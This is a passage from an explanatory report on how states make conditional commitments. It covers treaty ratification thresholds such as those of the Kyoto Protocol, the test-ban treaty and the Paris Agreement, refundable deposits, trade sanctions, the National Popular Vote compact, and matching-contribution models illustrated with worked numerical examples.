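The forest credit is the clearest case of a concession made to secure a ratification, because negotiators changed the figure for Russia alone. The trade agreement is harder to judge, because both sides wanted it for other reasons and Russia did not join the World Trade Organization until 2012.

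A pivotal country can win concessions only if the others believe it might refuse to ratify. In the ten-country example, the last country to ratify could in theory demand almost everything the other nine stand to gain. But it would lose its own gain of 2.0 by blocking the treaty, so the others might reject the demand and expect it to ratify anyway. Russia's hesitation was easier to believe, because the American withdrawal had removed the largest likely buyer of its spare allowances and made the protocol less valuable to Russia.

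The concessions that saved the treaty also weakened it, because a country that bought Russia's spare allowances could meet its limit without anyone cutting emissions. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, judged the protocol's limits too generous.

The first limits covered 2008 to 2012. Countries then agreed on a second set in the Doha Amendment, which needed acceptance from three quarters of the protocol's parties. It entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period it covered ended. The countries with new limits had mostly applied them in the meantime, so the three-quarters requirement neither caused nor prevented their efforts. The protocol still exists, but it has set no limits since.

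### The test ban and its 44 names

The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) forbids all nuclear explosions. Under Article XIV, it enters into force only after all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it. According to a factsheet by the CTBTO (2026), the organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force, the treaty has 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. It still lacks ratifications from nine of the 44 states: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan haven't signed it either.

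The missing states are the ones whose restraint matters most. Frontline (1999), an Indian magazine, describes the list as a device to bring in countries such as India, Pakistan and Israel, which were then thought able to build nuclear weapons. The clause gave India a veto over a treaty it had objected to before the text was finished. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) quotes India calling it "an unequal treaty". The Independent's *India blocks treaty to ban N-tests* reported that India and Iran refused to sign partly because the text did not commit the nuclear powers to a timetable for disarming.

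Patricia Lewis, who headed the United Nations' disarmament research institute until 2008, wrote in the foreword to Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009), a history of the negotiations, that states had accepted this burden because they believed they could not otherwise agree on a treaty. At the end of 2008, 148 states had ratified, but nine of the 44 had not. The treaty has gained 31 ratifications since then, but nine of the 44 are still missing, because Indonesia ratified in 2012 and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Russia did this to put itself on the same footing as the United States, according to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a guide to the treaty by the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

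In the terms of the earlier sections, this looks like an equilibrium in which a collection falls well short of its target. With nine ratifications missing, no state can bring the treaty into force alone or demand concessions for doing so, as Russia could with Kyoto. In theory, a government that wants the ban has nothing to lose by ratifying, because it would be bound only if the other 43 were too.

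Ratification can meet strong opposition at home. President Bill Clinton signed the treaty on the first day, but in 1999 it fell far short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the Senate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that opponents thought it would hold back the modernisation of American weapons and that other countries would cheat without being caught. An assurance that everyone else will sign doesn't answer these objections, just as the promise of a refund doesn't persuade a donor who doesn't want the good.

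Even so, nuclear testing has almost stopped. The CTBTO counts tests on ten occasions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before, and only North Korea has tested in this century. Over 90 per cent of the 337 planned monitoring stations and laboratories are running, and they have detected all of North Korea's declared tests. Much of what the treaty was meant to provide therefore exists even though the treaty is not in force. We can't tell how much of this is due to the treaty, because the United States, Russia, Britain and France had all suspended testing, at least for a time, before they signed it.

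But the informal halt protects less than the treaty would. Member states can demand an inspection of a suspected test site only once the treaty is in force, and a government can end its own halt whenever it likes. President Trump said in October 2025 that he had ordered tests to begin "on an equal basis" with other countries, though the United States had held none by September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, has warned that a single new test could set off tests by other countries (*UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, Korea Times, 2026).

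The 179 states could have agreed to apply the treaty among themselves, but they have little reason to, since most of them had no plans to test. In the ten-country example, nine countries could gain 1.7 each by going ahead without the tenth, so their threat not to do so was hard to believe. A test ban without the United States, China and Russia would add so little that the threat not to go ahead is credible, but the holdouts are willing to accept having no treaty in force.

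### Thresholds that no state could block

The negotiators of the Paris Agreement kept the Kyoto Protocol's thresholds of 55 parties and 55 per cent of emissions, but measured the share against global emissions. China produced about 20 per cent and the United States about 18, so the treaty could have taken effect without either of them, or even without both, since the other countries produced about 62 per cent. The two ratified together in September 2016, and the total passed 55 per cent on 5 October, less than six months after the agreement opened for signature.

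The Paris Agreement also committed its parties to less than Kyoto did. Each country sets its own emissions target and faces no penalty for missing it, so a holdout had little to gain from waiting and little to bargain over. Supporters had a reason to hurry, because a party could not give notice of withdrawal for the first three years, and the notice took another year to take effect. The agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, four days before Donald Trump won the American presidential election, so the United States could not leave until November 2020. It rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

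The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life in waters outside any country's control, needed ratification by any 60 states to take effect. UN Geneva's *UN 'high seas' treaty clears ratification threshold* (2025) reports that Morocco and Sierra Leone became the 60th and 61st parties in September 2025, a little over two years after governments adopted the text. The treaty took effect 120 days later, on 17 January 2026. By then it had 83 parties, according to IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force* (2026).

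The High Seas Treaty gained ratifications faster after it reached its threshold of 60, whereas support for Kickstarter projects tends to fall once they meet their goals. About 22 states joined in the next four months, compared with 61 in the previous two years. One likely reason is that only parties can vote at the first conference, which will settle many of the rules. Some governments may also just have finished their domestic procedures around then. The Environmental Law Institute's *Charting New Waters* (2026) records that China and Japan were among the states that joined after the threshold. The treaty had 86 parties by 17 March.

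A threshold of 60 states out of nearly 200 gave the early members little assurance. If the large fishing and shipping nations had stayed away, the first 60 would have taken on duties that their competitors did not have. They could accept this risk because the treaty mostly sets up procedures, such as the one for creating protected areas, whose burdens will come later.

### Assurance and the veto

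A higher threshold protects those who ratify, but it gives more states the power to stop the treaty from taking effect. Requiring ratification by a long list of named states is especially risky. If each of 44 states were 98 per cent likely to ratify, and each decided independently, all 44 would do so only about 41 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent each, the chance is about 1 per cent. Governments don't decide independently, which can help when one ratification leads to another but hurt when a state copies one that holds out, as Russia did with the United States.

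How much assurance states need depends on what a treaty requires of them. The High Seas Treaty could take effect with 60 parties because they gave up little by joining early. Under the test ban, the nuclear powers would have given up testing, perhaps permanently, and each wanted to know that its rivals had done the same. A lower threshold might have brought the ban into force years ago, but without the states whose participation mattered most.

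Negotiators can reduce the number of vetoes and still keep some assurance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required ratification by only three named states, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and by any 40 others. It entered into force in 1970. A treaty can also include a waiver, which lets the states that have ratified start without the missing ones after some years. But a waiver has the same weakness as the threat in the ten-country example, because a state that expects the others to go ahead may choose to wait. The test ban treaty has no waiver, only conferences on how to speed up ratification, and these can't change the list of required states. A bonus for early ratifiers, like the one that made landowners more willing to sell, would need a sponsor.

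In a 2008 article, Barrett recommends a different approach to climate change, with separate but linked agreements for individual gases. Each could have its own threshold, so a state that refused one would not hold up the others. A holdout would then have less to bargain with, but a smaller agreement would also give it fewer benefits for joining.

None of these designs requires membership to stay above the threshold. Under the general law of treaties, an agreement normally stays in force even if withdrawals take its membership below the number that brought it into force. The Paris Agreement could lose countries with half the world's emissions and still bind the rest. A state that ratifies because others have done so therefore has no guarantee that they will stay.

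## Enforcing conditional promises between states

A state that joins a treaty because others have joined cannot get a refund if they later leave or cheat. Crowdfunding backers do not face this problem because the platform takes their money or card details in advance, counts the pledges, and then either charges everyone or gives the money back.

No third party does all this for governments. The Secretary-General of the United Nations counts ratifications for many treaties, but a ratification is only a promise, and the count doesn't show which governments will keep theirs. Third parties have occasionally held money for a single exchange. In January 1981 the United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank, and Algeria released the money once 52 American hostages had left Iran. That worked because Iran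 had to do one thing, once, and anyone could see whether it had, whereas a promise to limit pollution for twenty years can't be fulfilled at a single moment.

| What a platform does | What states can use instead | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the money in advance | Deposits with a neutral body | A holder that every government trusts |
| Counts the pledges | Each state's own reports, and sometimes inspections | An agreed test of whether others have done enough |
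| Collects automatically | Threats to suspend a treaty, restrict trade or do less in future | A reason to carry out the threat |
| Returns the money | Release from future duties | A way to recover what a state has already done |

### Deposits paid in advance

In the ten-country example, a cut in pollution costs a country 1 and is worth 0.3 to every country, so a country that breaks its promise to cut gains 0.7. Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, propose removing that gain by letting each country pay a deposit in advance to a neutral institution, such as the World Bank. If all ten pay, the agreement begins, and each country gets its deposit back when it makes its cut. If any country refuses to pay, the institution returns the deposits and no country is bound.

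The deposit must be larger than the gain from free riding. If each unit a country contributes costs it a and benefits it by b, and it has promised c units, the deposit d must exceed (a − b) × c, which is 0.7 here. Suppose the deposit is 0.8 and all ten countries have paid it. If the other nine cut, a country gets 2.0 by cutting and 1.9 by cheating. If none of them cuts, it loses 0.7 by cutting and 0.8 by cheating. So it does better by keeping its promise whatever the others do.

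Paying the deposit is safe too, because a country gets its money back if anyone else refuses. But the scheme has the same weakness as Schmidtz's unanimity clause. If two countries refuse, neither can start the agreement by changing its mind alone, so failure is an equilibrium. A small administrative fee would make this problem worse, because a country that expects another to refuse would then do better to keep its money.

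Deposits also tie up funds. A country willing to spend at most 100 would have to cover its cuts and a deposit of 70 per cent of their cost, so it could promise cuts costing only about 59. Gerber and Wichardt suggest dividing the work into steps, with a new deposit for each. With ten equal steps, the same country could promise cuts costing about 93, although any country could then end the arrangement before the next step. In the published version, *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2009), the institution returns each deposit as soon as its owner has contributed.

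The main attraction of taking deposits in advance is that the institution never has to collect a fine. It only has to keep the deposit, and can require a country to prove that it contributed before getting its money back. By contrast, the European Union's Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 allowed for deposits only after a breach. A euro member that ran an excessive deficit and failed to correct it could have to make a deposit, which would later turn into a fine, but the demand needed the support of other members' finance ministers. In 2003 the ministers declined to take further action against France and Germany, and no government made such a deposit in the pact's first twenty years.

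In laboratory tests, deposits paid in advance have worked well when an agreement required everyone to join. Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, found that groups then came close to the best possible outcome. When an agreement could start with only some members, the deposits helped far less and sometimes did harm. A likely reason is that deposits stop members from cheating but give nobody a reason to join.

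Cherry and McEvoy (2017), in *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, then made the benefits of the public good uncertain, and the deposits still worked well. Even deposits too small to make cheating unprofitable helped people coordinate, which is encouraging because governments would probably resist large deposits. But the subjects had little reason to doubt that the experimenter would return their money. Western countries have frozen some $300 billion of Russia's reserves since 2022, and some governments would hesitate to leave money with anyone.

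### Answering a breach in kind

International law lets a state stop performing a treaty after another party seriously breaks it, which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) calls a material breach. In a treaty between two states, the victim may suspend or end the treaty. In a treaty among more than two, the other parties may do so if they all agree. A state that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any of the other parties may suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes every party's position, as it might in a disarmament treaty.

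The United States used this remedy in February 2019 against Russia, which it accused of building a missile forbidden by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Russia denied this and also suspended the treaty, which ended that August. No neutral body decided who was right. Both sides could then build such missiles again, but neither got back any of the nearly 2,700 they had destroyed between them. Suspension therefore releases a state from future duties but does not restore what it has already given up.

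The remedy suits arms control better than pollution, because a state can aim its new missiles at the offender but can't withhold clean air from one country. If one of the ten countries in the example stopped cutting pollution, the other nine could punish it only by stopping too, and each of them would lose 1.7 a year by doing so. That threat is hard to believe, as is their threat to abandon the treaty if one country refuses to ratify.

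Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, find the same flaw in tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the other side's last move. After one side cheats, the other is supposed to cheat in return. But both would gain by carrying on as before, so they can be expected to agree to do so. McEvoy (2013) concludes that a penalty between sovereign states must be large enough to deter and must be one that the others would actually impose.

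*Paying to Punish on a free ride* (McEvoy, 2025) describes laboratory experiments in which people sometimes paid to punish a member who broke an agreement, and those who had stayed outside the agreement were as likely to do so as its members. But McEvoy (2008) found that groups provided less of a public good when members could break their commitments and had to finance enforcement themselves, partly because many broke their commitments despite the enforcement. Provision rose significantly when an agreement needed everyone to join.

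### Trade measures and the Montreal Protocol

Countries can withhold trade from one country at a time, unlike clean air. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used trade restrictions to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. From 1990 its members could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Members later also stopped importing products that contained CFCs from those countries.

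The protocol's entry threshold was 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption in 1986. The protocol could not take effect before January 1989, and it did so on the first possible day, when its members already accounted for about four fifths of consumption.

Adding trade to the ten-country example shows how such a threshold and a trade ban work together. Suppose a country gains 0.2 from trading with each other country, and treaty members trade only with one another. The table shows what a country gets if it joins and makes its cut, or stays out and does not.

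| Other countries in the treaty | Gets if it joins | Gets if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 3.8 | 2.7 |

A country benefits from joining once seven others have joined. No country joining and all ten joining are both equilibria, so the trade ban turns free riding into a coordination problem. If the treaty takes effect only with eight members, countries can ratify it without the risk of ending up in a small group cut off from trade with the rest. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, likewise conclude that linking trade to a public good creates, at best, a coordination game.

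Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes this pattern in the refrigerant trade. As countries joined, the market for those outside shrank, until they had little choice but to join as well. India, which planned to expand its CFC production, resisted at first. In 1990 the members also agreed on a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

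Members had good reasons to carry out the threat. In the example, with nine members and one outsider, each member loses trade worth 0.2 and the outsider loses trade worth 1.8. In the real case, the ban also protected chemical companies in member countries from foreign competitors and kept factories from moving to places without limits.

The protocol had other advantages too. The chemical companies were developing substitutes, and a study for the American government found that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if no one else did. By contrast, a ban on trade with countries that burn too much coal would cover most of what the world makes. Casari and Tavoni (2024), in *Climate clubs in the laboratory*, tested a simplified version of the economist William Nordhaus's proposal for a club of countries that limit their emissions and put tariffs on outsiders. The club increased cooperation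 but not the total surplus. Penalties don't make a group richer if they cost as much as the extra cooperation is worth.

### Repeated play and proportional punishment

States deal with one another year after year, so each can make its future conduct depend on what the others have done. Heitzig and colleagues looked for a way to do this that the punishers would want to carry out. Under their rule, which they call Linear Compensation, the group's total stays the same after someone cheats, and only the shares change:

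new share = agreed share + (own shortfall − average shortfall) × factor.

Suppose ten countries have each agreed to cut 10 units a year, and that 100 units is the best total for the group. At that level, one more unit costs the country making the cut $10 million and is worth $1 million to each country. If one country cuts only 5 units, it saves up to $50 million and loses $5 million in benefits, so it gains up to $45 million.

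The offender's shortfall is 5 units and the average shortfall is 0.5. With a factor of 1.2, the offender's share next year is 10 + 4.5 × 1.2, or 15.4 units, and the others' shares fall to 9.4 each, so the total is still 100. The extra 5.4 units cost the offender at least $54 million. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now, that is at least $48.6 million today, which is more than the offender gained. The other nine states each save about $6 million, so they have no reason to let the offender off. If every state then contributes its full share, the shares return to 10.

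When the countries benefit equally, the factor must be at least 1/δ, where δ is today's value of a dollar next year. If that value is 90 cents, the factor must be at least about 1.11. Heitzig and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no country or group of countries can gain by departing from the rule, and that the countries would never all prefer to drop it.

The Kyoto Protocol had a similar rule but changed only the offender's next obligation, raising it by 1.3 times the shortfall. In the example, the offender would owe 16.5 units and the total would rise to 106.5. The extra 6.5 units would cost more than they were worth to the group, so everyone would have a reason to waive them. A country that never repaid would also escape the penalty. Canada, whose emissions were far above its Kyoto limit, gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011, and its withdrawal took effect a year later,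 two weeks before the first period ended.

Linear Compensation can't make anyone repay either, but the other countries do less in response. If the offender in the example kept cutting 5 units a year while the rest followed the rule, their shares would fall to 9.4, then 8.8, then 8.1, and to almost nothing in the twelfth year. This pressure would build slowly for a government facing an election in three years. The proof also assumes that the others can pollute more than they would have without any agreement. If there is a limit to how much they can pollute, the rule's ability to deter large shortfalls depends on the actual costs and benefits, and on how much governments care about the future.

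The rule has other demanding requirements. Everyone must be able to see what each country has contributed every year, and the countries must already have agreed on their shares, which Heitzig and colleagues leave to negotiators. An extra unit of contribution must also cost the same everywhere, as it would under worldwide emissions trading.

The game must also have no known end. If an agreement runs for a fixed number of years, nobody can punish cheating in the last year, so everyone cheats then. Countries then have nothing to lose by cheating the year before, and so on back to the first year. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) shows that deposits paid in small instalments can solve this problem. Suppose two countries have a two-year agreement. Each earns $60 million a year if both keep to it, nothing if both cheat, and $100 million if it cheats alone.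 If each leaves $40 million of its first-year earnings with a neutral holder until the end, a country that cheats in the second year gains $40 million but loses its $40 million deposit, so a slightly larger deposit makes cheating unprofitable. At the same discount as before, tying up the money costs each country about $4 million.

Instalments are cheaper than one large deposit at the start, although Salizzoni and colleagues recommend collecting more of the money early if members might withdraw. They suggest that governments could deposit their own bonds, or that a smart contract, a program that releases funds automatically, could hold the deposits. They acknowledge that someone must still be able to commit, and that their scheme shifts this burden from the players to the holder.

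### The offers made at Copenhagen

Around the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009, several governments offered to do more if others did. None of the offers came with a deposit, a penalty or an agreed referee.

| Government | Firm target for 2020 | Conditional offer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 20% below 1990 | 30%, if other developed countries made comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately | Stayed at 20% |
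| Australia | 5% below 2000 | 15% or 25%, depending on the strength of a global agreement | Stayed at 5% |
| New Zealand | None | 10% to 20% below 1990, under a comprehensive global agreement | Set a firm target of 5% in 2013 |
| Japan | None | 25% below 1990, if all major economies joined a fair and effective agreement | Replaced it in 2013 with a target slightly above 1990 levels |

The European Union's heads of government made their offer in March 2007 and kept the right to decide whether others had met the condition. In 2009 the European Commission proposed measuring comparable effort by income per head, emissions per unit of output, past emission trends and population growth. But other governments had not agreed to this test, and nobody outside the Union applied it.

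In May 2010 the Commission judged that the condition had not been met. It also estimated that the recession had lowered the yearly cost of the 20 per cent target from €70 billion to €48 billion, and that a 30 per cent cut would cost €81 billion. Some members wanted to go further anyway, but others, above all Poland, refused. The Union never adopted the 30 per cent target, but its emissions were about 24 per cent below their 1990 level by 2019 and more than 30 per cent below it in 2020, when the pandemic had closed much of the economy.

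The Climate Change Authority, an independent public body set up to advise the Australian government, concluded in 2014 that the country's conditions for going beyond 5 per cent had been met, but the government kept the 5 per cent target. Japan dropped its offer because it had shut down its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident of 2011.

These offers partly depended on one another. Because all four governments stayed at their lower figures, each could say that the others were not doing enough, which would have been harder had they all moved to their higher ones. A computer can check whether pledges on a crowdfunding platform meet one another's conditions, but it could not have checked these offers, because "comparable" and "adequately" are not numbers and there was no deadline after which the offers would bind or lapse. The governments could also have promised to move in proportion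 to one another, which would have made their offers matching commitments.

Penalties might not have made the offers effective. In *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) tested pledges approved by majority vote, fines for missing them and ratings by the other players, separately and together, and found that they did not reduce emissions. A fine for missing a pledge also gives people a reason to pledge little.

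### A conditional pledge between American states

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact is a conditional pledge with a threshold. Americans elect their president through 538 electoral votes, and nearly every state gives all of its votes to the candidate who wins that state. Members of the compact promise to give theirs to whoever wins the most votes nationwide, but only once they together hold 270 electoral votes, enough to decide the election.

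Campaigners launched the compact in 2006. Virginia joined in April 2026, bringing the total to 222 electoral votes, according to The Center Square's *Midterms Could Prove Fatal to Electoral College*. NPR's *An effort to circumvent the Electoral College may be within reach* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the members were 18 states and the District of Columbia, all led by Democrats. Democrats then won full control of Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which together have 61 electoral votes.

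The compact needs 48 more electoral votes. Without Pennsylvania's 19, the other four states would add only 42, and without Michigan's 15, the other four would add only 46. So if no other state joins, both Pennsylvania and Michigan are pivotal, and the compact also needs at least two of the remaining three. All five are battleground states, which candidates court because either party could win them, so they have more influence to lose than existing members. The governor of Pennsylvania and the incoming governor of Nevada are open to joining. The governor of Arizona, who used to support the compact, has not said recently whether her state should join.

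Support can also be fragile after a state has joined. In 2020, Colorado voters chose to stay in the compact by only 52 to 48 per cent, according to Daily Kos' *New polls find broad support for electing the president by popular vote*.

Unlike most treaties, the compact must meet its threshold again for every presidential election. It governs an election only if its members hold at least 270 electoral votes on 20 July of that year, so Worcester (2026), in *After Midterm Wins, Democrats Eye Replacing Electoral College With Popular Vote*, gives 20 July 2028 as the deadline for the next election. If withdrawals have taken the total below 270 by then, the remaining members can choose their electors in the usual way.

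A member state may withdraw at any time, but a withdrawal in the last six months of a president's term takes effect only after the next president or vice president has qualified for office. The rule covers the period when a state would be most tempted to leave. A state's voters might prefer one candidate in November while the country prefers the other, and its legislature would then want to keep the state's electoral votes for the local winner, but it would be too late to withdraw.

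Contributions to the compact are also easier to count than contributions to a climate treaty, since everyone knows how many electoral votes each state has. Each member has written its promise into its own law, so its officials would have to carry it out without a new decision by the legislature.

It is uncertain whether the courts would uphold the compact. The Constitution forbids states to make compacts with one another without Congress's consent, and NPR reports that some legal scholars think this one may break that rule. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said the Justice Department would challenge it, up to the Supreme Court if necessary. The courts might therefore strike down the compact before deciding whether a state could repeal its law in August of an election year and keep its electoral votes.

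## Matching commitments instead of thresholds

A matching commitment is a promise to contribute in proportion to what others contribute. It has no all-or-nothing target, so even a small total does some good, whereas a state that joins the National Popular Vote compact changes nothing until the members hold 270 electoral votes. Large donors to charity appeals sometimes make such promises on their own. *Understanding Collective Action* (Guttman 1978) models a group in which every member can promise to match the contributions of all the others.

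### Five countries that match one another

In the first stage of Guttman's game, each player announces a matching rate, the amount they will add for each unit another player contributes. In the second, the players see the rates and choose their basic contributions, and each then pays the matches they promised.

Suppose five countries each gain 0.4 from every unit that anyone contributes, and a unit costs 1. A unit is worth 2 to the group, but a country that pays for one alone loses 0.6, so none contributes. Now suppose the other four countries have each promised to match at a rate of m. A country that contributes one unit brings in another 4m, so it gains

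0.4 × (1 + 4m)

for a cost of 1. It at least breaks even if m is 0.375 or more. At exactly 0.375, its one unit becomes 2.5 units, which are worth 1 to it. If all five countries make a basic contribution of one unit, each also pays 1.5 in matches. The group then has 12.5 units, worth 5 to each country, and each is 2.5 better off.

Assume that a country contributes when it would just break even. No country then gains by announcing less than 0.375, because the other four would stop contributing and it would lose its 2.5. No country gains by announcing more either, because each unit it pays in matches costs 1 and brings it only 0.4. If all five had announced 0.5, one could drop its rate to zero and the other four would still break even. The rates therefore settle at just enough to keep the countries contributing, as pledges in a collection settle at just enough to reach the provision point.

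The countries can also settle on no matching at all. If nobody else matches, a country that wants to get the others started must add 1.5 units for each unit they contribute, and it gets back only 1. In this example, matching moves the threshold from the contributions to the matching rates.

Guttman's own conclusion is more optimistic. His model predicts that identical players with perfect information will provide the efficient amount without coercion. He later tested the approach in the laboratory in *Matching behavior and collective action. Some experimental evidence*. One person's contributions tended to rise with another's, and total contributions fell at first and then recovered. He took this as evidence against the conventional theory, in which each person treats the others' contributions as fixed.

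### The efficient rates

In the five-country example, every unit is worth 0.4. Usually, though, the first units of a good are worth more than later ones, and countries contribute a little even without matching. Boadway, Song and Tremblay (2006) work through this case with two countries, called Rome and Greece, in *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods*.

Let m be Rome's matching rate and μ Greece's. Rome can add to the good in two ways. If it contributes directly, Greece matches the contribution at rate μ, so each extra unit of the good costs Rome 1/(1 + μ). If it gets Greece to contribute more by matching, each extra unit costs Rome m/(1 + m). When both rates are 0.5, the first way costs 67 cents per dollar's worth of the good and the second costs 33 cents, so Rome raises its rate. Greece reasons the same way. They stop raising their rates when the two ways cost the same,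 which happens when m × μ = 1.

Rates of 1 and 1 meet this condition, as do rates of 2 and 0.5. When the condition holds, the countries' shares of the cost of each unit add up to one. Each country contributes until another unit is worth no more to it than its share of the cost, so the last unit's combined value to the two countries equals its cost.

Five identical countries would need a rate of 1, so that each paid a fifth of the cost of every unit. At a rate of 0.375, each would pay two fifths and stop once a unit was worth less than 0.4 to it, although the group should continue until a unit was worth 0.2 to each. Liu (2014) makes the general point that full efficiency needs higher rates, and so more ambitious promises, than a scheme that only leaves everyone better off than before.

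The benefits also depend on who can make a binding promise. Suppose Rome and Greece have 100 each, and each ranks outcomes by multiplying the size of the public good by the money it has left. This is the simplest version of the model's preferences. The last two columns show the results.

| Who can promise what | Rome pays | Greece pays | Rome's result | Greece's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither can promise anything | 33 | 33 | 4,444 | 4,444 |
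| Both can promise to match | 50 | 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Only Rome can promise to match | 25 | 50 | 5,625 | 3,750 |
| Rome promises 25 if Greece pays 75, and nothing otherwise | 25 | 75 | 7,500 | 2,500 |

When only Rome can commit, it offers to match Greece's contributions at a rate of 0.5. Greece then pays more than before, Rome pays less, and Greece ends up worse off than if neither had promised anything. *Pareto Improvement through Unilateral Matching of Public Good Contributions* (2014) calls this harm to the country receiving the match a transfer paradox and explains how a commitment device can avoid it.

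The last row is a threshold offer. It produces the efficient total of 100, but Rome takes all the gain, since Greece could get 2,500 by refusing and paying 50 alone. The offer works this well for Rome only if Greece believes that Rome would otherwise contribute nothing. If Greece expects Rome to contribute 33 after a refusal, Rome has to pay about 44 to Greece's 56. Rome then gets 5,556, slightly less than it gets by matching. Boadway and colleagues conclude that a country able to commit may prefer either kind of offer, depending on what would happen if the other country refused. They leave open what determines which countries can commit.

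### Conditions that may not hold

A matching rate is useful only if the others believe that the country offering it will pay. In the five-country example, once the others have contributed, a country saves 0.6 for every matching unit it fails to deliver. Boadway and colleagues point to broken aid pledges and broken promises under the Kyoto Protocol. Liu adds that setting efficient rates requires knowing what a whole country wants, which is hard to learn.

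The model also assumes that both countries contribute directly, so they cannot differ too much in wealth or in how much they want the good. In the table's example without matching, a country more than twice as rich as the other would pay for everything.

The number of players matters less in theory than in practice. In 1991, Danziger and Schnytzer extended Guttman's result to any number of players. Boadway, Tremblay and Song later combined matching with trade in emission quotas, and their results also hold for any number of countries. But it is easier to hold each member of a small group to its promise. If one of the five countries stops matching, the others lose 0.15 on each basic unit, so they have good reason to stop contributing. If there are fifty countries, each gaining 0.04 per unit, each must match at about 0.49. If one of them stops matching, the others lose only 0.02 per unit, which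 they may not notice.

Some countries also do better outside the scheme. The table shows what happens if the members match only one another and each makes a basic contribution of one unit, so that each contributes 2.5 in total.

| Members | Rate they need | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 2.5 | – |

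If one of the five leaves and the other four raise their rates to 0.5, the country that left gets 4 instead of 2.5. The four could punish it by refusing to raise their rates, but each would give up 1.5 by doing so. Only a group of three is stable without such threats, because the scheme collapses if any of the three leaves. Matching therefore has the same membership problem as the treaties in Barrett's models.

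Countries can also undo a match through their contributions to another public good. Suppose Italy matches Greece's spending on clean energy, and both countries later pay into a vaccine fund. In the model, Italy gives less to the fund to make up for its matches, Greece gives more, and both end up where they would have been without the match.

Boadway and colleagues also mention that matching rates could become too high. In this case, each country keeps raising its rate, expecting this to get the other to pay. Direct contributions shrink to nothing, and both countries are worse off than if they could not make promises. Boadway and colleagues think it reasonable to rule this out, because the countries would have to expect an unstable outcome at every step.

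### One price for every country

Countries can agree on one rule that binds everyone or no one, instead of announcing separate rates. Suppose each of the five countries proposes a contribution, and a treaty binds them all to the lowest proposal. Raising the common level by one unit costs a country 1 and brings it 5 × 0.4 = 2, so each proposes as much as it can afford. A high proposal is safe because a country never has to contribute more than it offered, while a low one leaves every country worse off, including the one that made it.

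In *How to design climate negotiations*, MacKay, Cramton and colleagues (2015) propose that governments negotiate a common commitment of this kind, a global carbon price, under the slogan "I will if you will". They argue that governments cannot solve the climate problem by choosing their own targets and reviewing one another's progress, which became the approach of the Paris Agreement two months later.

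Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft, in *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation*, prefer a single carbon price to a set of emission limits because the price is an obvious focal point, whereas limits give each government its own number to haggle over. Each country could charge the price through a tax, tradable permits or both. It would also keep the revenue, so it would face less risk than under international permit trading, where it might have to buy permits abroad.

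In *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) tested the idea with game theory and a laboratory experiment. A uniform commitment produced more cooperation than individual commitments like those in the Paris Agreement, and more than common commitments tailored to each party, as in the Kyoto Protocol. It also benefited most from enforcement. This supports the proposal, although the subjects did not have to defend a carbon price to voters.

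A uniform rule is hardest to agree on when countries differ. Suppose one of the five countries gains only 0.1 per unit instead of 0.4. Each unit on the common level would cost it 1 and bring it 0.5, so it would propose zero and the other four would get nothing. Each of those four has a net gain of 1 per unit on the common level, so they could persuade the fifth by each paying it a little more than 0.125 per unit. The five countries would then have to negotiate payments as well as the common level.

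### Offers that depend on how many others join

Governments that can't agree on one rule could each state their own condition for contributing. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) designed a scheme for this in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*. Each person chooses a threshold k and offers to contribute if at least k people contribute in total. The scheme then picks the largest group whose members' conditions all hold. With five people, if three require at least three contributors, a fourth requires all five and the fifth refuses, the first three contribute.

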